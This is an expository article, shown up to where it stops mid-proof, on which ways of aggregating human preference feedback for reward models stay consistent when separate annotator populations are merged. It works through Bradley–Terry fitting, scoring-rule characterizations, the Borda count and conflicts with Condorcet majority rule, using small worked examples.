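# Which ways of aggregating human feedback stay consistent when separate feedback populations are merged

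## Merging feedback and what it means for a rule to be consistent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. Annotators, often paid workers, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer collects many such comparisons and uses them to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model further to produce responses with high scores. Fitting the reward model is a purely statistical problem if the annotators all want the same thing, but if they want different things, it also determines whose preferences prevail, so the developer is in effect running an election.

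Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the theory can offer to the training of language models. One of the theory's older questions is what happens when two electorates merge. Suppose annotators in two countries compare the same responses, and the reward model fitted to each country's data puts response *a* above response *b*. If a single reward model is then fitted to the pooled data, it seems obvious that *a* should stay above *b*, since no annotator has changed their mind. Some rules guarantee this, but many familiar ones don't, and those that do have to give up other properties people want from a voting rule, above all respect for majorities.

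### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, and that the chance of an annotator picking *a* over *b* depends only on how far apart the two rewards are:

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

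The sign $\succ$ means "beats". Equal rewards give even odds. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Fitting the model means running this backwards, from observed choices to rewards. Let $\#\{x \succ y\}$ be the number of times $x$ beat $y$ in the data. The log-likelihood of a set of rewards is

$$L(r) = \sum_{(x,y)} \#\{x \succ y\}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big),$$

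and training looks for the rewards that make it as large as possible. (In practice developers flip the sign and minimise. The rewards also come out of a neural network, so they aren't a free list of numbers, and this is what lets a reward model score responses that no annotator has seen.)

With two responses, the fit matches the observed win rate exactly. If *a* won 6 comparisons out of 10, the best fit gives it a lead of $\log(6/4) \approx 0.41$, for which the formula returns 60%. With more responses, the fit generally can't match every win rate. Ten responses make 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, but the ten rewards have only nine independent differences.

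Adding the same constant to every reward leaves $L$ unchanged, so only differences between rewards matter. A best fit may not exist, because if a response beats others and never loses, $L$ keeps rising as that response's reward grows without limit. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, shows that a finite best fit exists if and only if, whenever a chain of comparisons connects two responses, a chain of wins also leads from each to the other.

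Giving each response one number, its reward, always puts the responses in a single order, perhaps with ties. But a group of people can collectively prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, which no set of rewards can reproduce. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists this built-in transitivity as a well-known limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. A *preference model* avoids it by giving every pair of responses its own number, the share of annotators who prefer the first, but these shares don't by themselves determine which response is best overall.

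The order of the rewards matters because of what comes next. In the standard set-up, as Halpern and colleagues lay it out, training starts from a base model that produces response $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, and would ideally end at

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pulls. If $r(a) > r(b)$, training makes *a* more likely relative to *b* than it was before. Reverse the two rewards and training does the opposite. When $\beta$ is large even a small gap in reward moves a lot of probability, so a reversal that looks trivial in the reward model can be quite visible in the finished product.

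The Bradley–Terry model was built around a single judge who perceives quality imprecisely. Fitting it to the pooled answers of many people treats $r$ as one judge's reward and people's disagreements as that judge's mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues call this a "leap of faith" and give it as a reason to check by other means how the fitted rewards behave. Consistency under merging is one such check.

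### Where separate populations come from

A *feedback population* is a group of annotators whose comparisons someone collects, and perhaps models, separately from those of other groups. A developer may have several because it buys annotation from two vendors with different workers and instructions, or because it runs a new collection round whenever it has a new model to compare. It may also sample countries separately because people's ideas of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures. In other cases, the comparisons are held by organisations, such as hospitals, that cannot share raw data but can share a fitted model. The same mathematics applies outside AI. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) uses the examples of voters in two cities of one country and matches in the two halves of a sports season.

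Feedback can be merged as data, before a model is fitted, or as outputs, after separate models are fitted. For a study of kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney. They pooled the answers and fitted one Bradley–Terry model to them. Lee and colleagues, working with a food rescue charity, asked stakeholders which of two organisations should get an incoming donation. They fitted a separate model to each stakeholder's answers and combined the models' predictions by a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues, who describe both systems, suggest that good behaviour of the fitted rewards might justify switching from combining outputs to pooling data.

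If a rule is consistent under merging, a developer who has fitted each population separately already knows part of the pooled result, because wherever the separate results agree, the pooled result matches them. This is useful when refitting is expensive, and more so when the data can't be moved and so can't be pooled. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) adds a political motive, which is to stop a central planner from gaining anything by dividing the electorate strategically. Under an inconsistent rule, whoever draws the boundaries between groups may be able to report that every group chose *b*, although the same people counted together would have chosen *a*.

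### Profiles, points and majorities

Social choice theory assumes tidier data than RLHF supplies. Its basic object is the *profile*, which lists every annotator's ranking of a fixed set of responses. The string *abc* means that *a* is ranked first, *b* second and *c* last. If $P$ and $Q$ are the profiles of two groups with no members in common, merging them gives the profile $P+Q$, which lists the rankings of everyone in both groups.

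*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how real feedback differs from the profiles that the theorems assume. The possible responses are endless, each annotator sees only a few of them, the annotators may not represent the people the model will serve, and the developer wants a function that can score new responses, while an election only has to produce a winner. The theorems therefore describe an ideal case, but their negative results carry over to real feedback better than their positive ones. If a rule loses a shared verdict even when every annotator has ranked every response, missing data won't fix it, whereas a guarantee proved for complete rankings may well fail once most of the comparisons are missing.

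Two ways of reading a profile go back to eighteenth-century France. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each candidate 0 points for every last place, 1 point for every next-to-last place and so on up, and adding the points over all voters. The total is the *Borda count*. A response earns one point for each response an annotator ranks below it, so its Borda count is also the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all annotators. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed comparing each pair of candidates by majority vote. A response that a majority of annotators prefers in each of its pairwise comparisons is the *Condorcet winner*.

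The two can part company in a very small profile. Let three annotators rank *abc* and two rank *bca*. A majority of 3 to 2 prefers *a* to *b*, and the same three prefer *a* to *c*, so *a* is the Condorcet winner. Now count the comparisons won:

- *a* wins 3 against *b* and 3 against *c*, for a Borda count of 6;
- *b* wins 2 against *a* and all 5 against *c*, for a Borda count of 7;
- *c* wins 2 against *a* and none against *b*, for a Borda count of 2.

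So *b* has the highest Borda count, because nobody ranks it last. Condorcet's proposal can also fail, since there may be no response that beats all the others. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) starts from these two difficulties, and much of the theory of merging is about how to accommodate both.

### Four levels of agreement

The requirement that what the two populations agree on still holds in their union has four relevant versions, depending on what the rule returns. For a profile $P$, $f(P)$ is the set of winners, $r_P$ the fitted rewards, $F(P)$ the set of complete rankings the rule returns, and $\ell(P)$ the set of lotteries it returns, where a lottery assigns probabilities to responses.

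| Agreement on | Condition | Name |
|---|---|---|
| winners | $f(P+Q) = f(P)\cap f(Q)$ whenever the two sets overlap | reinforcement |
| a pair | if $r_P(a)>r_P(b)$ and $r_Q(a)>r_Q(b)$, then $r_{P+Q}(a)>r_{P+Q}(b)$ | separability |
| a complete ranking | $F(P+Q) = F(P)\cap F(Q)$ whenever the two sets overlap | ranking consistency |
| a lottery | $\ell(P)\cap \ell(Q) \subseteq \ell(P+Q)$ | population-consistency |

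Rules return sets because responses can tie. Usually the set has one member, and reinforcement then means that a response that wins in both populations also wins in the union. The equality also constrains ties. If *a* and *b* tie in $P$ while *a* alone wins in $Q$, then *a* alone must win in the union, so the annotators in $Q$ break the tie in $P$. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, also study a weaker requirement, under which shared winners must still win in the union but other responses may win too.

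Separability applies to rankings as well as rewards, with "$r_P(a)>r_P(b)$" meaning that *a* ranks above *b* in the output for $P$. It covers only strict preferences, so if either population ties *a* and *b*, it doesn't constrain their order in the merged output.

Some rules return lotteries, which assign probabilities to the alternatives, such as half *a* and half *b*. This is reasonable for language models, which already sample their responses. If a rule selects this lottery for each population, possibly along with others, population-consistency requires the rule to select it for the union too. The rule may also select lotteries for the union that it did not select for every population.

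All four conditions apply regardless of population size, so the shared verdict must hold even if one vendor has a hundred times as many annotators as the other. Brandl and colleagues make this explicit in their original statement of population-consistency, which describes each population by the shares of its members who hold each ranking and lets the union be any mixture $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, restate it for numbers of voters, with the sum $P+Q$ as the union. They also assume that copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result. Any ratio of sizes can therefore be reached by copying populations, and the two versions differ little. The conditions also cover more than two populations, because ten populations can be merged one after another and the shared verdict holds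 after each merge.

### Agreement on everything is rare

The conditions differ in how often they apply. If two rankings of five responses are drawn at random, they agree on any given pair half the time, have the same top response one time in five, and match completely one time in 120. They agree on at least one pair unless one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, which also happens one time in 120. Separability would therefore apply to nearly every such merger, and ranking consistency to hardly any. Real populations share tastes and will agree more often, but the order of these frequencies cannot change, because two groups with the same complete ranking also have the same winner and agree on every pair.

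A condition that seldom applies is easier to satisfy. The Bradley–Terry model gives a neat illustration. Merging two datasets adds their counts, and the log-likelihood is a sum over counts, so

$$L_{P+Q}(r) = L_P(r) + L_Q(r).$$

If the same list of rewards maximises both terms on the right, it also maximises their sum. Bradley–Terry training therefore preserves agreement on the complete list of rewards. This guarantee has almost no practical use, because two populations will practically never produce identical rewards. When they agree only that *a* belongs above *b*, the two terms are maximised by different lists, the sum is maximised by a third, and the argument does not establish how that third list orders *a* and *b*.

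Young and Levenglick make the same point about committees. Two committees may agree that *a* is best but disagree about the order of *b* and *c*. Reinforcement then requires *a* to win in the joint meeting, while ranking consistency requires nothing, because the two rankings differ. They add that ranking consistency isn't strictly weaker than reinforcement. They construct a rule that puts the response with the highest Borda count first and orders the other two by a separate test. This rule preserves every shared winner, but two groups that get the same complete ranking can get a different one when merged. Separability guarantees both properties for rules that always return a strict ranking, because a rule that keeps every shared pairwise order also keeps any shared ranking and any shared winner.

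### The same words for different conditions

These distinctions are easy to lose because the literature uses the same terms for different conditions. Young and Levenglick use "consistent" for both winners and complete rankings. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) uses "reinforcement" for complete rankings and "reinforcement at the top" for winners, while Brandt and colleagues use "reinforcement" for winners. Noothigattu and colleagues define separability for pairs, as in the table above, and note that it is also called consistency. In work on sports and other paired comparisons, the pairwise condition appears as "order preservation". *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (2017) applies it to cases where all players have played the same number of matches. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* restricts "reinforcement" to groups with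 identical sets of winners, which leaves out the tie-breaking case. Dai and Fleisig use "consistency" differently, for reward gaps that hold in every sufficiently large subset of annotators.

To interpret a theorem that some rule is "consistent", one therefore needs to know which output the theorem concerns. From here on, the four names in the table keep their meanings, and *consistency under merging* refers to the general idea behind them.

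### Nine annotators

One small example is enough to separate most of the rules. Population $P$ has six annotators and population $Q$ has three.

| Ranking | Annotators in $P$ | Annotators in $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 2 | 1 |
| *bca* | 2 | 0 |
| *cab* | 2 | 0 |
| *bac* | 0 | 2 |

Counting who prefers what, pair by pair, gives the following.

| Pair | $P$ | $Q$ | $P+Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 4–2 | 1–2 | 5–4 |
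| *a* against *c* | 2–4 | 3–0 | 5–4 |
| *b* against *c* | 4–2 | 3–0 | 7–2 |

The last column is the sum of the other two. Every annotator ranks all three responses, so these are *balanced comparisons*, meaning that within each population every pair is compared equally often. $P$ has circular preferences, which no reward model can reproduce. Its annotators prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, each by 4 to 2, although no single annotator's preferences are circular. $P$ is also symmetric, since replacing *a* by *b*, *b* by *c* and *c* by *a* throughout leaves it unchanged. All three annotators in $Q$ rank *c* last. The profile comes, with the responses relabelled, from a proof in Brandt and colleagues, who credit it to Keyvan Kardel.

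Social choice theory and the work on human feedback offer five ways to aggregate such data. The oldest is to give each response points according to its place in each annotator's ranking and add up the points. A second approach follows the majority on each pair of responses, at least where those majorities form a ranking. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators in total. Maximal lotteries randomise between responses, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would be more popular on average. The fifth approach keeps the data separate, trains a reward model for each population, and combines the rewards.

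## Adding scores across annotators

A positional scoring rule gives each response points for its place in each annotator's ranking and adds them up. With $m$ responses, the rule is a list of $m$ numbers $s_1, \dots, s_m$, where $s_k$ is the number of points for $k$-th place. The Borda count uses $m-1, m-2, \dots, 0$. *Plurality*, the rule in British and most American elections, uses $1, 0, \dots, 0$, so only first places count. *Antiplurality* uses $1, \dots, 1, 0$, so the winner is the response that the fewest annotators rank last. The totals rank all the responses, so a developer could use them directly as rewards.

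Let $S_P(x)$ be the total for response $x$ in population $P$. Merging adds the totals, $S_{P+Q}(x) = S_P(x) + S_Q(x)$, and consistency follows in a line for each condition:

- Separability: if $S_P(a) > S_P(b)$ and $S_Q(a) > S_Q(b)$, adding the two inequalities gives $S_{P+Q}(a) > S_{P+Q}(b)$.
- Reinforcement: no merged total can exceed the highest total in $P$ plus the highest total in $Q$, and a response reaches that sum exactly when it comes top in both.

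Annotators don't have to count equally. A developer can multiply one population's totals by any positive number, say to make up for having too few annotators from one country, and any verdict the populations share will still hold after the merge. If a vendor discovers that one batch of annotations was careless, it can subtract that batch's points without changing the rest.

Merging groups by adding their scores requires only each group's totals, not the original ballots. A hospital that can't release its annotators' rankings of ten responses can release ten totals and the number of annotators, even though each annotator might have submitted any of 3,628,800 rankings. In *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues study how much space such a summary needs under different voting rules when some votes arrive late. The number of annotators matters if the groups are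 to be reweighted. Suppose 1,000 annotators give *a*, *b* and *c* Borda counts of 1,200, 1,100 and 700, and another 100 give them 90, 150 and 60. Adding the counts, *a* beats *b* by 1,290 to 1,250. Giving the two groups equal weight means dividing each total by its group's size before adding, and *b* then wins by 2.6 to 2.1.

### Nothing but sums will do

Scoring rules are essentially the only rules with these properties. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* surveys more than forty theorems characterizing such rules. The two most important for merging date from the 1970s, and both assume the same three background conditions. *Anonymity* means that it doesn't matter which annotator holds which ranking. *Neutrality* means that relabelling the responses relabels the result and changes nothing else. *Continuity* means, roughly, that a large enough group can outvote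 any group of fixed size.

Smith proved the theorem for rankings in 1973. Unlike earlier work, his required procedures to handle electorates of every size, which let him compare two bodies of voters with their union. Young gave a shorter proof a year later, and Merlin (2003) presents it in full in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*. A rule that turns profiles of rankings into one collective ranking, possibly with ties, is anonymous, neutral and separable if and only if it is a scoring rule. The scoring rule can be simple, as above, or *composite*, which means it uses further sets of points to break ties. Such a rule is continuous if and only if it is simple.

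Young's 1975 theorem gives the corresponding result for rules that select a set of winners. Such a rule is anonymous and neutral and satisfies reinforcement if and only if it picks the winners of a simple or composite scoring rule. Requiring continuity again restricts these to simple scoring rules.

Besides separability for strict preferences, the theorem for rankings requires two conditions on ties. If *a* leads *b* in one population and ties with it in the other, *a* must lead in the union, and if they tie in both populations, they must tie in the union. Without these conditions there are contrived counterexamples, such as the rule that declares all responses tied when there are fewer than ten annotators and uses the Borda count otherwise.

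Neither theorem guarantees that higher places earn more points. A rule that gives the most points for last place satisfies all of their conditions, and so does a rule that gives no points and always declares a tie. A further condition, monotonicity, requires that moving a response up in someone's ranking never worsens its result. Smith showed that this condition holds exactly when a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one.

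Composite rules appear because sums can be compared in stages. Suppose a rule ranks responses by first places and breaks ties by second places. If one annotator ranks *abc* and another *bca*, then *a* and *b* have one first place each, and *b* wins because it also has a second place. With a million copies of this pair, *b* still wins, by a million second places to none. But adding a single annotator who ranks *acb* makes *a* win by one first place. The rule in effect gives a second place an infinitesimal value, so small that no number of second places adds up to one first place. Infinitesimals add as ordinary numbers do, so the rule preserves every verdict that separate populations share, and only continuity excludes it. Dropping continuity therefore adds only a choice of tie-breaks.

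### Where the points come from

Surprisingly, a condition on merging forces a rule to use points, even though the condition is not stated in terms of them. The proof is geometric. Three responses have six possible rankings, and a profile is a vector that counts the annotators who gave each one. In the order *abc*, *acb*, *bac*, *bca*, *cab*, *cba*, population $P$ of the nine-annotator example is $(2,0,0,2,2,0)$ and population $Q$ is $(1,0,2,0,0,0)$. Merging two populations adds their vectors.

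Fix two responses, *a* and *b*, and take all the profiles for which the rule puts *a* above *b*. By separability, adding two such profiles gives another, and so does copying one any number of times. (The proof extends the rule to fractional and negative counts, so that profiles become points in ordinary space.) These profiles therefore form a convex cone, a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points and the ray from the origin through each point. The profiles that put *b* above *a* form another cone, and the two don't overlap. Ties can't fill a solid region between them, because adding a small fraction of an *a*-above-*b* profile to a tied profile breaks the tie.

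Two convex regions that don't overlap have a flat boundary between them, a hyperplane. Such a boundary amounts to a list of weights $w$, one for each ranking, such that

$$\sum_{\text{rankings } L} w_L\, n_L > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \text{ above } b, \qquad \sum_{\text{rankings } L} w_L\, n_L < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; b \text{ above } a,$$

where $n_L$ is the number of annotators with ranking $L$. So every annotator pushes the comparison between *a* and *b* by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. This is already most of the theorem.

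The last step uses neutrality to show that the push equals the points for *a*'s place minus the points for *b*'s place. If one annotator has *acb* and another has *bca*, swapping the names *a* and *b* gives the same profile, so the rule must tie them. The rule must also tie *a* and *b* when there is one annotator each with *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, which is a small version of $P$. If it put *a* above *b*, then replacing *a* by *b*, *b* by *c* and *c* by *a* would show that it also puts *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, which no ranking can do. Merlin shows that symmetric profiles like these generate every profile in which *a* and *b* occupy each place equally often, so the rule ties *a* and *b* in all such profiles. The order of the two can then depend only on how many more times *a* than *b* occupies each place, and the weights reduce to one value per place.

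This leaves the boundary, where the weighted sum is zero. If the rule is continuous, *a* and *b* tie there. Otherwise the same argument applies inside the boundary, which has one dimension fewer, and produces a second set of points for breaking ties. This can go on for at most $m-1$ rounds.

### Feedback that is not a ranking

Smith and Young both assumed that every voter submits a ranking, but annotators mostly pick one of two responses, press a thumbs-up button or give a rating out of seven. Myerson (1995) removed this assumption in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*. He had approval voting in mind, where people mark every candidate they find acceptable. Two people with the same ranking may well mark different candidates. For example, if their utilities for three candidates are $(1, 0.1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.9, 0)$, the first has reason to approve only the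 favourite and the second to approve the top two.

In Myerson's version the ballots can be anything, as long as there are finitely many kinds. Let $\alpha(v)$ be the number of people who cast ballot $v$. The theorem has three conditions, with anonymity built into the use of counts:

- reinforcement, for the winners in two districts and their union;
- neutrality, in the form that any relabelling of the alternatives has a matching relabelling of the ballots;
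- *overwhelming majority*: for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, if $n$ is large enough then $F(n\alpha + \beta) \subseteq F(\alpha)$. Copy one electorate often enough, and a fixed group of newcomers can at most choose among its tied winners.

Any rule $F$ that satisfies all three is a scoring rule in a broader sense. Each ballot $v$ gives each alternative $i$ some number of points $S_i(v)$, and the winners are the alternatives that maximise $\sum_v S_i(v)\,\alpha(v)$.

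The theorem leaves very little freedom when applied to ordinary RLHF data, where each ballot is one comparison. By neutrality, a response's points can depend only on whether it won the comparison, lost it or wasn't in it. If comparisons are balanced, every response appears equally often, so its losses equal a constant minus its wins. Any such rule that gives more points for a win than for a loss then ranks responses by the number of comparisons won, which is the Borda count. If comparisons are unbalanced, the choice of points can change the ranking. With one point per win and none otherwise, a response that wins 400 of 1,000 comparisons ranks above one that wins 90 of 100. Subtracting a point for each loss reverses the order, because the scores become −200 and 80. Both rules are consistent under merging, but only the one that subtracts losses looks usable.

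The theorem fails without neutrality. Myerson constructs a rule with four alternatives and three kinds of ballot that meets the other two conditions, but no assignment of points reproduces it. Developers may not want neutrality, since they may wish, for instance, to favour refusals over answers to dangerous questions. They can do so and keep reinforcement by giving votes for a refusal more weight, because the totals are still sums. A fixed head start, however, can break reinforcement. Suppose a refusal starts with 10 extra points and trails by 6 on the ballots in each of two populations. It wins by 4 in each, but when the populations are merged it trails by 12 on the ballots and loses by 2.

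Myerson also gives a strategic reason to like reinforcement. Under a rule with reinforcement, if a group can turn a win for *i* into a win for *j* by changing its votes, the same change can't turn a win for *j* into a win for *i* when the other votes are different. With one minor technical condition, this property also implies reinforcement. For a developer, it means that adding a thousand comparisons to promote *j* over *i* won't promote *i* instead because of what other annotators said.

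### Why the Borda count

The theorems don't determine how many points each rank gets, but there are several reasons to choose equal steps between ranks. Young found one in 1974, when he added two conditions to neutrality and reinforcement and showed that only the Borda count, which uses equal steps, satisfies all four. *Faithfulness* requires that when there is just one annotator, that annotator's favourite wins. *Cancellation* requires that if every pair of responses is tied in a majority vote, all the responses win.

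The case of three responses shows why. Let first, second and third place be worth $s$, $t$ and 0, and suppose one annotator ranks *abc* and another *cba*. Every pair is tied at 1–1, so cancellation requires the three totals to be equal. The totals are $s$ for *a*, $2t$ for *b* and $s$ for *c*, so $s = 2t$. The gaps in score between adjacent places are therefore equal, and faithfulness makes them positive.

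Cancellation is a natural requirement when feedback consists of pairwise comparisons, because the Borda count is the only scoring rule that can be computed from them. If one annotator with *bac* and one with *cab* replace the two above, every pair is still tied 1–1, but the joint plurality winners change from *a* and *c* to *b* and *c*. The comparisons alone therefore don't determine the plurality result. Nitzan and Rubinstein's *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* extends Young's result to rankings of the responses, without requiring each individual's comparisons to be transitive. This suits annotation, because a single annotator's comparisons are sometimes circular.

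The Borda count also gives majorities some protection. A *Condorcet loser* is a response that loses to each of the others in a majority vote. It wins fewer than half of its comparisons, so its Borda count is below average and it can't come first. Among simple scoring rules, only the Borda count has this guarantee. Plurality can choose a Condorcet loser. If four annotators rank *abc*, three *bca* and two *cba*, then *a* wins under plurality with four first places, although five of the nine annotators prefer *b* to *a* and five prefer *c* to *a*. The Borda counts of *a*, *b* and *c* are 8, 12 and 7, so *b* wins under Borda.

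Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, also derives the Borda count, but he replaces Young's reinforcement, which he considers "a very strong condition", with a much weaker one. If several populations produce exactly the same strict ranking, its top response must also come top in their union. Nearly every voting rule in use satisfies this condition, so most of the restriction comes from a modified version of Kenneth Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Arrow's condition lets the collective order of *a* and *b* depend only on how each person orders those two. Maskin lets it depend also on how many other alternatives each person places between them. Only the Borda count satisfies both of Maskin's conditions together with anonymity, neutrality, continuity and a condition that resembles monotonicity. The weak consistency condition is still needed, because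 a rule devised by Gendler satisfies all the others and isn't the Borda count.

Maskin defends the modification by appealing to strength of preference. Suppose 45 annotators rank *acb* and 55 rank *bac*. The Borda counts are 145 for *a*, 110 for *b* and 45 for *c*. If the 45 now move *c* to the bottom, the counts become 145, 155 and 0, and *b* overtakes *a* although nobody has changed how they rank those two. Arrow's condition forbids this. Maskin thinks it is reasonable, since people who rank *c* between *a* and *b* probably see a wider gap between those two. He proves that the expected gap in utility is larger for them, provided that an observer cannot tell the alternatives apart in advance.

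This proviso is a problem for language models. The developer generates the responses that annotators compare, so they aren't an arbitrary draw, and some may be nearly identical. If *c* is replaced by nine near-copies of itself in the first version of the example, the lead of *a* over *b* grows from 35 points to 395, although nobody's preference has become any stronger. Distance in a ranking measures strength of preference only if the responses are spread fairly evenly, which the developer would have to arrange.

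### The majorities that lose

Condorcet's objection to scoring rules, in 1785, was that all of them sometimes pass over the Condorcet winner. The nine annotators show why no choice of points avoids this. Again let the three places be worth $s$, $t$ and 0. In $P$ each response takes each place twice, so all three get $2s + 2t$. In $Q$, with one *abc* and two *bac*, the totals are $s + 2t$ for *a*, $2s + t$ for *b* and 0 for *c*. The union has

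$$S(a) = 3s + 4t, \qquad S(b) = 4s + 3t, \qquad S(c) = 2s + 2t.$$

If first place is worth more than second ($s > t$), *b* beats *a* by $s - t$ points. The Borda counts, for example, are 10 for *a*, 11 for *b* and 6 for *c*. Yet *a* is the Condorcet winner of the union, beating *b* and *c* by 5 to 4 each. Setting $s = t$ doesn't help, because *a* and *b* then tie. Nor does $s < t$, because *b* would then beat *a* even when the only annotator ranks *abc*. The argument still holds if further responses are added at the bottom of every ranking, so it covers any number of responses from three upwards. By Young's theorem, there are no other anonymous and neutral rules with reinforcement, so no rule with all three properties can always elect the Condorcet winner.

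The two methods disagree only because of $P$. A scoring rule treats the circular preferences in $P$ as a tie, so $Q$ determines the winner. Donald Saari, a leading defender of the Borda count, considers this correct. Majority voting adds the 4–2 preference for *a* over *b* in $P$ to the 2–1 preference for *b* over *a* in $Q$, so *a* beats *b* 5–4.

The Borda count can overrule a majority larger than 5 to 4. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with colours that has the same form as the earlier profile of five annotators. Two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Red wins by a Borda count of 7 to 6, although three of the five put blue first. Without green in the set, blue would win by 3 to 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard red's win as a defect of RLHF itself, because Bradley–Terry training on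 balanced comparisons orders responses by their Borda counts. A defender of the Borda count could reply that everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. The strength of that reply depends largely on whether those two people's placing green between red and blue is evidence that they strongly prefer red to blue.

More responses make it worse. Let a share $q$ of the annotators put *b* first and *a* second, and let the rest put *a* first and *b* last. Per annotator, *b* earns $q(m-1)$ points and *a* earns $q(m-2) + (1-q)(m-1)$, so *a* wins whenever

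$$q < \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

With three responses the favourite of anything under two thirds of the annotators can lose. With ten, so can the favourite of 89%.

Plurality avoids this failure. Merlin reports that it is the only simple scoring rule that always elects a response that more than half of the annotators rank first. But plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, and pairwise comparisons don't determine its winner. The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser and never puts a Condorcet winner last, though it can put one next to last. A developer who wants to keep shared verdicts can choose which majorities to follow, but can't follow all of them.

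### When rewards must be linear in features

So far each response's score could be any total its points added up to. A reward model is more constrained because it computes rewards from features of the responses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the reward of a response $x$ is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for all responses. This makes many rankings impossible. If *a* and *b* differ only in length, and so do *c* and *d*, a reward model that ranks the longer of the first pair higher must do the same for the second pair. There may therefore be no weights that rank the responses in the order of their Borda counts.

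One rule that Ge and colleagues consider is *leximax plurality*. From the responses that some choice of weights can rank first, it picks the one that the most annotators rank first. With that response fixed in first place, it fills second place from the responses that can still come second, again picking the one that the most annotators rank first, and it continues this way to the bottom. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule is ranking-consistent (they call this "separability"), that it always ranks first any response that a majority of annotators rank first, and that a winner can't lose by moving up in an annotator's ranking.

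Consistency follows from working down the ranking one place at a time. Suppose two populations yield the same ranking, and the ranking for their union matches it down to some point. Let $x$ be the next response in the populations' shared ranking. Any response with more first places than $x$ in the union has more in at least one of the populations. The rule can only have passed it over there because no weights could put it in that position. This depends on the features, not the annotators, so the rule must pass it over in the union too.

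This argument works only if the two rankings are identical. If two populations agree only on a single pair, merging them can reverse the order of that pair. Suppose *a* is longer than *b*, and *c* is longer than *d*, with no other difference within either pair, and suppose the features allow any of *a*, *c* and *d* to be ranked first. In one population, four annotators put *c* first and three put *d* first. The rule ranks *c* first, hence above *d*, so it must also rank *a* above *b*. In the other population, four put *a* first and three put *d* first, so the rule again ranks *a* above *b*. In the merged population, *d* has six first places, while *a* and *c* have four each. The rule now ranks *d* first, hence above *c*, so it must favor the shorter response in both pairs and rank *b* above *a*.

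## Following the majority on each pair

When separate populations choose the same response, scoring rules still choose it after the populations are merged, but they sometimes overrule a majority. Condorcet's followers would rather respect the majority, even if merging sometimes overturns a shared choice. Suppose a developer settles on *b* although most annotators prefer *a*. Those annotators could replace *b* with *a* in a straight vote between the two. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only response that cannot be replaced this way.

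Hardly anyone disputes that the majority should decide between two responses. In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for two alternatives, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and lets any extra support break a tie. People disagree about which method to use when there are three or more alternatives.

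Foley and Maskin (2025) defend what they call the "majority will principle" with an example election in which 45% of voters rank Red > Purple > Blue, 25% rank Purple > Red > Blue, and 30% rank Blue > Purple > Red. Purple beats Red by 55% to 45% and Blue by 70% to 30%, but plurality elects Red. If Blue's supporters moved Blue to the bottom of their rankings, Purple would have 55% of the first places and win under any sensible rule. Nobody would have changed their mind about Red and Purple, so Foley and Maskin conclude that Purple should have won from the start.

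A reward model ranks all the responses, so majoritarians want it to get the whole order right, not just the winner. Ge and colleagues use *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires that if the majorities on all the pairs form a ranking, the rewards must give the same ranking. The condition does not apply when the majorities form a cycle.

### A conflict with reinforcement

We can use the nine annotators to show, without Young's theorem, why a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can't also satisfy reinforcement. We first assume that the rule is anonymous and neutral.

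1. Population $P$ is symmetric, so the rule must declare a three-way tie there.
2. In $Q$, *b* beats *a* by 2 to 1 and *c* by 3 to 0. It is the Condorcet winner, so it wins alone.
3. Only *b* wins in both populations, so reinforcement requires *b* to win alone in the union.
4. In the union, *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 5 to 4, so the rule must elect *a*.

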